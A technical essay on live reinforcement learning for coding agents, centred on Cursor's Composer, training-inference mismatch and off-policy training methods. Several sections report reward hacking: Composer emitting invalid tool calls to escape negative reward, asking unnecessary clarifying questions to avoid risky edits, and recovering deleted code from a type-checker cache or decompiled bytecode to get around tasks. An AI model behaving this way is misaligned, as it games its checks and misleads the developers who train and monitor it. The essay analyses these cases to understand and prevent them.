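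In simulated training, Cursor kept its hardware busy by generating new attempts while it was still updating the weights on previous ones. This made the data slightly off-policy. Cursor limited the problem by sending new weights to the serving machines at every step, even in the middle of an attempt, and by making training use the same parts of the network that the serving software had chosen. Live training instead waits for data from the current model. Cassano said that it is fully on-policy, but that processors sit idle for long periods and each update has to be very large.

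Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Cassano explained that simulated training teaches the model to reason and use tools, and that live training can't replace it because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor's reinforcement learning, called live training "the cherry on top".

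### The A/B results for Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report three improvements to Composer 1.5, measured in A/B tests on users of Auto. For scale, the table also shows an earlier Cursor experiment. In it, Heule, Jia and Jain (*Improving agent with semantic search*) measured the effect of giving the agent a tool that searches code by meaning.

| Measure | Live training | Semantic search |
|---|---|---|
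| Agent's code stays in the codebase | +2.28% | +0.3% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | about −2.2% |
| Latency | −10.3% | not reported |

These changes are modest. If the percentages are relative and users previously kept 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82. If 10 of every 100 sessions previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, 9.7 would now. Still, live training compares well with the search tool, which Cursor regards as necessary for the best results. In codebases with at least 1,000 files, the search tool increased the amount of code that users kept by 2.6%. That figure slightly understates how much the tool helps when it's needed, because many requests don't need it.

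Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes, confidence intervals, the length of the tests or the number of updates between the versions they compared. They also don't say how often a checkpoint fails the evaluation suites, or how large a drop counts as significant. Without a rejection rate, it is hard to know whether the release gate makes much difference.

If the training reward uses the same user reactions as the A/B test, the test shows only that training improved those reactions. This is useful to know, since training can fail even at that, but the model may have learned to please users without writing better code. An independent measure, such as the number of bugs users later find in the agent's code, would be stronger evidence.

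### Broken tool calls

Composer works by sending *tool calls*, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Sometimes a call is invalid and the tool can't run. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to produce an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of solving a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of

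0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

A broken call never enters the training data, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. It therefore earns a higher reward on average than an honest attempt on this task, and on any other task with less than a 50% chance of success. Tab's reward also gave 0 for doing nothing, but Cursor chose that value to make the model hold back weak suggestions, while Composer's 0 was an accidental result of data cleaning.

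The policy gradient makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely because their average reward is negative. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, everything else becomes more likely, including the broken call, even though it is never rewarded directly. If Composer starts with a 5% chance of breaking the call, and its only alternative is an honest attempt, the gradient toward breaking it is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.019. This gradient grows as broken calls become more common, until their share reaches 50%.

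Subtracting a baseline can make the problem worse. Suppose the average reward across all tasks is 0.2 and the training software subtracts it from every score. The omitted examples still contribute nothing, which is now equivalent to earning the average reward of 0.2. An honest attempt is better than being omitted only if its expected reward is above 0.2, which requires more than a 60% chance of success.

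Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call is penalized as much as a failure, a real attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success. A smaller penalty might not be enough. If a broken call received a reward of −0.1, breaking the call would still have a higher expected reward on tasks with less than a 45% chance of success.

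The same risk arises whenever a developer leaves a type of failure out of the training data. Some developers exclude attempts that exceed the maximum length. Cursor's technical report cites a study by Du and colleagues in which this made the model's outputs get longer too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from excluding these attempts in small experiments and kept them in Composer 2's training.

### Clarifying questions

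Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. When an edit looked risky, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say this incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function, so the editing rate would have fallen sharply without intervention.

They don't explain the quirk, but a baseline could produce one like it. Imagine four equally common types of edit with success rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, their expected rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the average is 0.2. If training subtracts the average from each edit's reward and scores a question as zero, the model learns to ask questions instead of making the two riskier types of edit. The average of the remaining edits then rises to 0.6, which puts the 70%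 edits below average. The model stops making those too and is left with only the safest edits, even though the 70% edits were useful.

This hack is harder to fix than the broken calls, which are never useful. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to leave the code alone when the user has only asked a question. A flat penalty for questions would encourage careless edits. The evaluations for Composer 2 include one set of ambiguous requests and another in which the model should not edit the code.

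Cursor discovered the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize it, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how. Such a gradual decline is easy to miss when each checkpoint only has to match the one before. If the editing rate fell by 0.5% per release, no single drop would look alarming, but after 40 releases, or just over eight days at Cursor's fastest pace, the rate would be 18% lower.

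### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it by definition improves the model.

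A reward hack is possible only where the reward doesn't capture what users want. In both of Cursor's cases, users could see the problem, but the training reward didn't reflect it. A user whose agent stopped working after a broken call may have complained, but Cursor was leaving those examples out of the training data. A user who had to answer an unnecessary question may have been annoyed, but this didn't outweigh the reward the model gained by avoiding a risky edit. Cursor's staff had to notice the pattern and change the reward.

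Users are even less help with faults they can't see. Suppose Composer stops a program from crashing by hiding the error, or writes a login page with a security hole. The program runs, so the user keeps the code, and both of Heule and Katz's measures record a success. If someone finds the fault three weeks later, Cursor may already have released a hundred more checkpoints, each trained to produce more code that looks good to users. A simulation can catch more of these faults because its designers can add hidden tests for them.

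Cheating on simulated tasks is sometimes caught too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes two cases from training the model on large numbers of synthetic tasks. In one, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools that use AI agents, not through user complaints. In a real project, many users would have been happy with the result.

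Real users provide information that a simulation lacks, particularly about whether the agent understood a vague request or was pleasant to work with. But Cursor's cases suggest that the agent needs as much monitoring in live training as in simulation.

### Longer tasks make feedback rarer

The five-hour cycle depends on users responding within an hour or so. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to do more work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. A user who replies every 20 minutes gives 24 reactions in an eight-hour day. If users replied every four hours instead, each would give only two, and Cursor would need twelve times as many users or twelve times as long to fill a batch of the same size.

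The cycle also can't end before the reactions arrive. If Cursor trained only on tasks that finished within five hours, it would leave out the longest ones, and as with the broken calls, training wouldn't penalize the model for failing at them. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it later as tasks grew longer.

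Jackson and colleagues see a benefit in longer tasks, because the user judges a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Each reaction is then a more meaningful verdict on the whole task, but it is harder to tell from that reaction what the model should have done differently at any particular step. This difficulty is known as *credit assignment*.

### Hints in Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 addresses credit assignment with a technique that Cursor calls targeted RL with textual feedback. If the model calls a nonexistent tool midway through a long task, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it.

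Cursor instead inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools, and computes the probability that the same model gives each token with the hint in its context. For that turn only, training moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward these targets. The usual reward still applies to the whole trajectory.

The usual loss for this kind of training is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

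D = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π_hint(a) ).

If the model gives the nonexistent tool a probability of 60% and a valid one 40%, and the hint changes these to 5% and 95%, D is 1.14. D falls to zero once the model assigns the same probabilities without the hint as with it. A negative reward would only train the model to avoid the nonexistent tool, but the hint also shows which tool to use.

The method works only if a person or program has spotted the mistake and can describe it, and if the model already behaves better when given the hint. Cursor used the method in the main training of Composer 2.5 for problems ranging from coding style to communication, but doesn't say whether it also did so on live sessions. The method would suit live sessions, since it needs only one attempt per request and a user's complaint could supply the hint. OpenClaw-RL, an open-source system, takes its hints from users' replies.

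Cursor also expanded simulated training for Composer 2.5, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and creating harder ones as the model improved. In some tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that an agent had deleted from a codebase. Cursor didn't mention real-time RL in the announcement.

### After Composer 2.5

Cursor's more recent models come from a partnership with SpaceXAI, and Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, reports that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers and agents work. Cursor doesn't say exactly how it used this data. If the model learned to predict the text, as is usual with data on that scale, the data could safely come from older models, because the on-policy condition applies to the policy gradient, not to ordinary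 prediction.

Grok 4.5 was trained with reinforcement learning on difficult problems in simulated environments, many of which AI agents built and tested. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run that gave more weight to problems taking many hours. Neither announcement mentions real-time RL, so it is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle or has adapted it to tasks that take longer than five hours.

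According to the Grok 4.5 announcement, Cursor had accidentally included an earlier copy of its own codebase in the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench tasks drawn from that code. The company couldn't tell how large the advantage was, so it left out the CursorBench score and removed the code from the training data for future models.

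## How stale or mismatched the training data can be

Cursor's live training waits for each checkpoint to reach users and collect their reactions, which leaves processors idle and little time for testing. Whether the wait is necessary depends on how much off-policy data the training method can tolerate. Researchers have tested this in recent experiments, nearly all on math and coding problems with checkable answers. Some experiments concern staleness, and others concern training-inference mismatch, which affects even data that is seconds old.

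### Different probabilities from the same weights

A language model calculates a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. A serving program such as vLLM or SGLang and a training program such as FSDP or Megatron can get different logits from the same weights, because computers round numbers and the effect of rounding depends on how each program organizes the calculation.

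Even the order in which numbers are added can change the result. BF16, a common number format for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which BF16 can represent exactly. Real programs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller, but they still build up over a model's many layers.

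The two programs add in different orders partly because they use different *kernels*, the small routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that serving software relies on kernels built for fast generation that training software can't use. Even the same kernel may group its sums differently when it processes more requests at once, so the probability of a token can depend on how busy the server is. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that serving software also produces one token at a time, while training software processes the whole text in parallel.

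Some developers also serve the model at lower precision to save time and memory. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated text in FP8, which has only four significant binary digits, and trained in BF16. Generation became 10–20% faster for a model with 8 billion parameters and 30–50% faster for one with 30 billion, but the mismatch grew.

The largest differences arise in *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one processes the token, and the output then changes by far more than the rounding error. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the logits from the two programs in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For a model without experts, the differences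 stayed close to zero, about what rounding would produce. For a mixture-of-experts model, most were also close to zero, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the programs chose different experts in more layers.

### The mismatch ratio

Suppose the training program gives a token the probability p and the serving program, which generated the token, gives it q. The *mismatch ratio* is k = p / q, the importance weight for two programs running the same policy. Yu and colleagues show that it can be written as

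k = p + (1 − p)eᵋ,

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)). In their measurements, the typical size of ε hardly depended on how likely the token was, but the effect of ε on k depends on this a great deal. If ε is 2 and the training program gives the token a 10% chance, the serving program gives it 1.5% and the ratio is 6.7. If the training program gives it 99%, the serving program gives it 93% and the ratio is only 1.06.

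Multiplying a token's gradient by k corrects for how often the serving program picks that token after a given *prefix*, the text before it. But the serving program also generated the prefix, and k doesn't correct for how often that prefix occurs. Correcting for that would require multiplying together the ratios of all the earlier tokens, and this product is too noisy to use on long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, each token's correction is negligible, but the last token's prefix is 2.7 times as likely under the training program as under the serving program.

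Zhang and colleagues derived a bound on the resulting error in the total gradient. For a response of T tokens, the error is at most 2BΔT² if the two programs' probabilities for the next token differ by at most Δ and each token's gradient has size at most B. The bound grows with the square of the length because differences between prefixes accumulate from token to token, and the errors at each token then add up. Ross and colleagues' bound for imitation learning has the same form for the same reason. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 after roughly 100 updates, which multiplies the bound by 9 to 16.

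### Training collapse on fresh data

VeXact is a serving program that computes the same probabilities as its developers' training program, down to the last bit. To measure the damage from mismatch, the developers trained models with VeXact and with vLLM, so the mismatch was the only difference between the runs.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that the average gap with vLLM was small, but in each batch a few tokens had log-probabilities that differed by up to about 1.0. At that maximum, one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In one sentence about a competition problem, the serving program's most likely continuation was "that", while the training program's was a colon and a line break.

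The first experiment used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, and made one update per batch, so none of the data was stale. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with vLLM improved for 280 updates and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a high-school math competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534.

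A second experiment used GRPO, which gives each answer an *advantage*, positive if its reward is above the average for its prompt and negative if below. GRPO makes several updates per batch, so it must measure how far each token's probability has moved since the model generated that token. The developer can take the original probability from the serving program's log or recompute it with the training program. The VeXact team tried both on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

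With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 updates, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after about 1,665 updates. With vLLM and logged probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but not to zero. Training with VeXact also remained stable in runs with other random seeds and with a Llama model.

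Recomputing the probabilities hides the mismatch because it treats the text as if the training program had generated it. This biased the updates, and the bias differed between answers with positive and negative advantages. Using logged probabilities avoids this mistake, but the gradient still comes from the training program, and a change that improves the model there may not improve it in the serving program. In the first ten updates of a small test, 17.3% of tokens became more likely despite a negative advantage or less likely despite a positive one with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

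The collapse was also hard to detect early. With recomputed probabilities, the usual estimates of KL divergence between the old and new policies looked normal for 700 updates, even though the reward was already falling. Rewards from a live product are much noisier than rewards from math problems, so a developer might not notice the fall in reward either. Releasing a checkpoint every two hours would not help, because data from the current checkpoint has the mismatch too.

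### Limiting the importance weights

Yu and colleagues calculated that, for one trained mixture-of-experts model, multiplying by the exact mismatch ratio raised their bound on the gradient's error more than twentyfold. Tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratio's variance.

Developers therefore usually limit the ratios. They may *truncate* the weights with a cap like YouTube's, often 2, or *mask* them by discarding tokens or whole responses whose ratios fall outside a set range. Yu and colleagues propose a cap of 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The cap is 3.07 for a token with a 10% chance and 1.02 for one with a 99% chance, which limits both to the same difference in log-odds. A fixed cap of 2 would mostly affect unlikely tokens.

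They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school math with each method. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on five math benchmarks. Each result for a trained model is the mean of three runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
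| Fixed cap for each token | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens outside a range masked (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap on the whole response's ratio | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Cap that depends on the probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The new cap has the highest average for every model, but it beats masking by less than a point each time, which is about as much as results vary between runs. The choice of limit matters more than it appears to from the table. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap to 1.13, which affected about as many tokens as their own method, the first model's accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below its level before training. Raising very small ratios toward 1 reduced the model's accuracy to 6.0%.

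Capping the weights can also make low-precision serving usable. Qiu and colleagues found that FP8 generation noticeably reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy when they didn't correct the mismatch. With the weights capped at 2, its accuracy matched that of a model trained entirely in BF16.

The VeXact team used its mismatch-free runs as a target for corrections. The best combination, which capped each token's ratio and discarded whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch, came close to the results with VeXact. But these corrections throw away data, and without a mismatch-free run for comparison, developers have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

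### Lower learning rates

Results from longer runs are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that collapsed after about 300 updates. They tried several types of limited importance weight, and only truncated weights for single tokens prevented the collapse. The others delayed it, but the eventual collapse was worse than with no correction.

Composer would reach 300 updates in about two months if it made one in every five-hour cycle, and Tab would reach 300 in less than four weeks. A correction that works in a short test could fail after the loop has been running for a few months.

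Zhang and colleagues found that the mismatch and the gradient noise both grew during training, and that reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch. This suggests that the mismatch depends on how training changes the weights. They also give a mathematical reason for using smaller steps when gradients are noisy. The expected progress from an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the harm from noise is proportional to its square. Making the learning rate ten times smaller therefore reduces the expected progress per update to about a tenth and the harm to a hundredth.

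Starting with a low learning rate wastes time, so the schedule kept the original rate until some time after response length suddenly grew, then halved it at regular intervals down to a tenth of the original. For the 4-billion-parameter model, response length jumped at about update 110, and halving the rate every 204 updates kept training stable, while halving it every 250 only delayed the collapse. The schedule also stabilized runs in which masked weights alone had failed.

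Lowering the learning rate suits a training run that is meant to end. A model in a live product has to keep up with its users, so its learning rate can't keep falling indefinitely. Even if the rate stopped falling at a tenth of its original value, the model would adapt more slowly.

### Making the two programs match

Other remedies reduce the mismatch instead of correcting for it. The simplest is to use a more precise number format, such as FP16, which has 11 significant binary digits where BF16 has eight. Qi and colleagues found that FP16 made training more stable, but newer results are less encouraging. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, FP16 improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points over no correction, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed much as it had with BF16.

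*Routing replay*, which Cursor also used for Composer 2, makes the training program use the experts that the serving program chose. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters. The company also froze the router's weights and ran the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding at higher precision in both programs, but it doesn't report how much each measure contributed. Qiu and colleagues tested the router's precision separately. Running the router in FP8 along with the rest of the model clearly increased the mismatch, but keeping only the router in BF16 removed most of the increase. Running the router in the 32-bit format FP32 helped little more.

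Making both programs perform identical arithmetic solves the problem completely. VeXact does this by sharing one implementation of the model with the training program and using kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1*, which describes an open-source training framework, reports that the framework can also keep the difference in log-probabilities at exactly zero, though so far only for Qwen 3 models. Kernels with a fixed order are generally slower. In ordinary training, this raises the developer's costs only while generating practice answers, but in live training it would make every reply to a user more expensive.

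### Gaps from the way a product is served

Even with identical arithmetic, the data won't match the model's probabilities if the product doesn't sample directly from them. Many systems use *nucleus sampling*, which adds tokens to a pool from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 99%. It then drops the rest and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This prevents an improbable token from ruining a long task. If the kept tokens add up to exactly 99%, a token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a dropped token's probability falls to zero.

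If the serving program drops unlikely tokens before sampling and the training program ignores this, the training program uses the wrong probabilities and adjusts tokens that the serving program could not have produced. Reflection used nucleus sampling with a 99% limit for Beam. It recorded which tokens remained at each step, and the training program scaled the probabilities over the same set.

Conversations with several turns create another mismatch, because a model reads and writes tokens but a product usually stores text, and the same text can correspond to different sequences of tokens. For example, a model might produce "unhappy" as "un" followed by "happy", but the stored word could be converted back into a single token. LMSYS says that software between the turns may also drop earlier reasoning or reformat tool calls. The training program then processes a different sequence from the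 one the model processed, and the logged probabilities no longer match it. Miles solves this by keeping the exact tokens the model produced and converting only the new messages at each turn. A company that has saved only the text of its users' conversations can't recover the original tokens with certainty.

### Training while the model is still working

Staleness is often deliberate, because agents take very different amounts of time to finish their tasks. During Beam's training, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. In about one in five updates, at least one attempt had run for more than six hours. If each update had waited for the slowest attempt, most of the processors would have been idle.

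Reflection therefore generated attempts and updated the model at the same time, sending out new weights even in the middle of an attempt, as Cursor did for Composer 2. With this *asynchronous training*, several versions of the model may contribute to one attempt. On average, the tokens used in training came from a version five updates old. The KL divergence between the generating and training policies was 0.000087 right after a restart, when the data was fresh, and typically 0.00022 during the run. Staleness therefore seems to have added more divergence than the mismatch that was present even with fresh data, though both figures are small. Training remained stable for four weeks and more than 100 million attempts.

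Five updates seems to be within the usual range. LMSYS reports an average lag of 1.7 updates, or less than eight minutes, in an example run with Miles. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that records which version of the model produced each token and excludes tokens above a maximum age from the update. If too few tokens in an attempt are fresh enough, it drops the whole attempt. It also excludes any token whose importance weight is outside a set range.

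Asynchronous training can leave early batches with few long attempts, because short ones finish first, and the model could then learn a false connection between length and reward. Upstage collects several batches' worth of attempts before the first update, then fills each batch with attempts of different lengths. Reflection discards attempts that exceed a deadline, though it sets different deadlines for different kinds of task.

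Upstage also removes attempts that failed because the test environment crashed. This is reasonable if the model didn't cause the crash. But if the model can cause crashes, it has the same incentive to do so as Composer had to make broken tool calls.

### Mu-GRPO: up to 1,024 updates on the same data

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested far greater staleness. Standard GRPO typically makes about four updates before it generates new answers. Their version, Mu-GRPO, makes 1,024 updates with one very large set of answers before generating the next. A run of 4,096 updates needs four sets instead of 1,024, so the developer switches between generation and training much less often. Each set starts out fresh and becomes staler with every update, so the average staleness is about 512 updates.

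Ordinary GRPO performs poorly under these conditions because of *clipping*, which stops it from pushing a token's probability further once the probability has changed by 20%. After hundreds of updates on the same data, many tokens have reached this limit, and the model learns little more from them. Tian and colleagues relaxed the limits so that a token's probability could rise to five times its original value or fall toward zero. The model then learned quickly at first but later collapsed.

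They traced the collapse to answers with negative advantages. Repeated updates made some tokens in these answers more than 10,000 times less likely than when the model wrote them. Ignoring only those tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but ignoring the tokens that came after them did.

The cause is that GRPO doesn't correct for the prefix. Suppose one token's probability has fallen to 0.0001 of its original value, the next token's has fallen to 0.9 of its, and the earlier tokens' probabilities haven't changed. The current model would almost never write this prefix, so the correct weight for the next token is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009. GRPO weights that token by its own ratio alone, 0.9, which is 10,000 times too large. Mu-GRPO avoids this by discarding any negative-advantage answer that contains a token whose probability has fallen so sharply.

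The table shows the average accuracy on five math benchmarks, with the total training time in brackets.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per set | GRPO, 1,024 updates | Mu-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% (22.7 h) | 18.3% (19.3 h) | 22.9% (18.6 h) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% (23.7 h) | 41.8% (17.9 h) | 48.0% (18.1 h) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% (20.5 h) | 25.5% (13.3 h) | 29.7% (12.4 h) |
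| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% (58.2 h) | 41.2% (23.6 h) | 48.2% (25.9 h) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% (61.9 h) | 60.2% (54.5 h) | 68.6% (51.3 h) |

With the stale data, ordinary GRPO lost between 4 and 9 points. Mu-GRPO recovered all of that loss for four models and most of it for Qwen3-8B, and was 1.5 times as fast as standard GRPO on average. M2PO, an earlier method that masks the tokens responsible for most of the variance, scored at most 1.4 points below standard GRPO and sometimes exceeded it, but it saved less time. Tian and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, chosen by its score on the same benchmarks, so the table would not show a decline late in training.

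Fresher data still helped somewhat. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 48.0% with four sets of answers, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. In another test, Tian and colleagues trained on a single fixed set and varied the number of updates. Accuracy was 41.9% after 157 large-batch updates and 44.2% after 1,259 small-batch ones, so the gain from making more updates on old data outweighed any harm from the added staleness.

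The method also worked with asynchronous training. Its accuracy was 47.7% with lags of up to 1,024 updates, compared with 47.9% for GRPO with lags of up to four. The training processors spent 0.6% of their time waiting, down from 24.2%. On programming problems, Mu-GRPO reached 38.6% in 46 hours, while standard GRPO reached 39.3% in 99 hours.

### An objective that doesn't assume fresh data

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replaced the policy gradient with a method called OAPL. It maximizes the reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the policy μ that generated the data. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r, the best policy π* for this goal satisfies

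β log( π*(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x),

where V(x) = β log E[exp(r/β)] and the average E is over answers from μ. OAPL estimates V from a group of answers to the same prompt and then trains the model to minimize the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

OAPL works with old data because the equation holds for every answer, whichever policy wrote it. The target includes the probability under μ, so OAPL doesn't need importance weights. Using the log from the serving program also handles the mismatch in the recorded probabilities.

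For example, suppose μ solves a problem half the time, a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and β is 1. Then V is 0.62. The target for a correct answer is 0.38, which makes it 1.46 times as likely, and the target for an incorrect one is −0.62, which makes it 0.54 times as likely. A model that meets both targets solves the problem 73% of the time, and further training on the same data no longer changes it. To improve it further, the developer generates new answers with the improved model, which becomes the new μ.

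This is close to the weight-free design that Cao and colleagues analyzed, with the policy that generated the data as the reference. In their experiments, Ritter and colleagues used different values of β to estimate V and to run the regression. Using two values makes tuning easier, but the targets no longer correspond exactly to a valid set of probabilities, so the theory applies only approximately.

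In tests on competition math, OAPL sent new weights to the serving program every 50 updates, while GRPO used importance weights and data at most one update old. OAPL was more accurate than GRPO on all three sets of problems. It also trained stably when it sent new weights only every 100 updates.

For programming, Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to try to match DeepCoder, an open model trained with a modified version of GRPO. They generated answers with the starting model, trained on them for about 400 updates, and repeated the process once with a smaller set of problems. The resulting model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on a standard benchmark after training on about 200,000 answers instead of 650,000. However, they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured themselves. They also chose the best of four checkpoints.

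### Which methods need fresh data

The plain policy gradient needs data from the current policy, and it can fail even with that data if the serving and training programs don't match. GRPO with standard clipping works with a lag of a few updates but loses accuracy at a lag of 1,024. Importance weights allow longer lags if the developer limits large weights and discards answers whose prefixes the current model would no longer write. OAPL worked with lags of 50 to 400 updates without importance weights.

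These results weaken the case for releasing a checkpoint every few hours. A developer could instead serve one version for longer, make many updates with the collected data, and test the result before releasing it. If Composer's developer collected one batch every five hours and released a version after 50 updates, as in Ritter and colleagues' math experiments, releases would be more than ten days apart.

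Training on old data would be harder with live use than the experiments suggest. Mu-GRPO and OAPL need several answers to the same prompt, which live requests don't provide. A developer would have to estimate the expected reward another way, such as with a separate model, and errors in that estimate would affect every update made from the old data.

A user's reaction may also become a poor guide over time, unlike a correct math answer, because the user's project or expectations may change. Live training leaves more time for such changes, since 50 updates take ten days in Composer's cycle but perhaps a few hours in a laboratory. None of these methods corrects for them, so a developer who collects data for longer has to check whether the oldest reactions still predict the newest ones.

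## OpenClaw-RL and its successors: learning from one user's replies

Cursor can collect fresh data for every update because many people use each checkpoint at once, but a personal assistant may have only one user, who gives it a few tasks a day and rarely rates the results. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that works with the files and tools on its user's computer. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that trains OpenClaw's underlying model on the user's replies. They first published the system in March 2026 and later revised the training method.

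### From a reply to a vote

The assistant sends its requests to a server that runs the model and records each exchange. Every new request includes what followed the model's last action, either a reply from the user or the output of a tool. The system trains only on the main conversation, not on background requests such as those that organize the assistant's memory.

A second model, the judge, reads the action and what followed it, then votes +1, −1 or 0. If it votes several times, the majority vote is used. Its instructions are to vote +1 when the user moves on or says thanks, or when a tool runs without an error; −1 when the user rephrases the request or asks for a correction; and 0 when the evidence is unclear.

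These rules are crude in places. A user who asks for a change counts as dissatisfied, even if they just had a new idea. A tool call that runs without an error counts as a success, even if it was pointless, so the model could earn rewards by running harmless commands. A user who gives up and closes the window sends no further message for the judge to evaluate, so the failure never enters the training data. Composer's broken tool calls showed what can happen when a developer leaves a type of failure out of that data.

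Serving, judging and training run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait. Each time the system collects 16 training examples, it updates the model and sends the new weights to the server.

### Learning from a hint

Users often say what was wrong with the model's last action, for example, "you should have checked the file first". The judge condenses such a correction into a hint of one to three sentences, leaving out anything unrelated to the mistake.

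The system then uses the hint much as Cursor does for Composer 2.5. The model with the hint in its request is the teacher, and the same model without the hint is the student. This is *on-policy distillation*, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on text the student wrote.

The combined loss adds the vote and the hint. For position *i* in the reply, leaving out PPO's limits on the importance weights, it is

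Lᵢ = −r ρᵢ − Σᵥ wᵥ Δᵥ ρᵥ.

In the first term, r is the vote and ρᵢ is the importance weight of the token the model wrote. The second term covers the student's four most likely tokens at that position. For each token v, wᵥ is its share of the four tokens' total probability, ρᵥ is its importance weight, and Δᵥ is log π_hint(v) − log π(v), limited to between −1 and 1. If the judge found no hint, the second term is zero.

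Suppose a user has asked for a more casual explanation. Without the hint, the student would begin its reply with "Step" 60% of the time and "So" 20% of the time, with two other words sharing the rest. With the hint, the probabilities are 10% for "Step" and 60% for "So". The logarithms of the ratios of the new probabilities to the old are −1.79 and 1.10, which the limits reduce to −1 and 1. Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives −0.6 for "Step" and +0.2 for "So", so training makes the model less likely to start with "Step" and more likely to start with "So". The vote of −1, by contrast, lowers the probability of every token in the reply, including the ones that were fine.

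In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, replies grew steadily longer without the limits on Δᵥ, until half the replies hit the maximum length and were incomplete, compared with a fifth when the limits were used.

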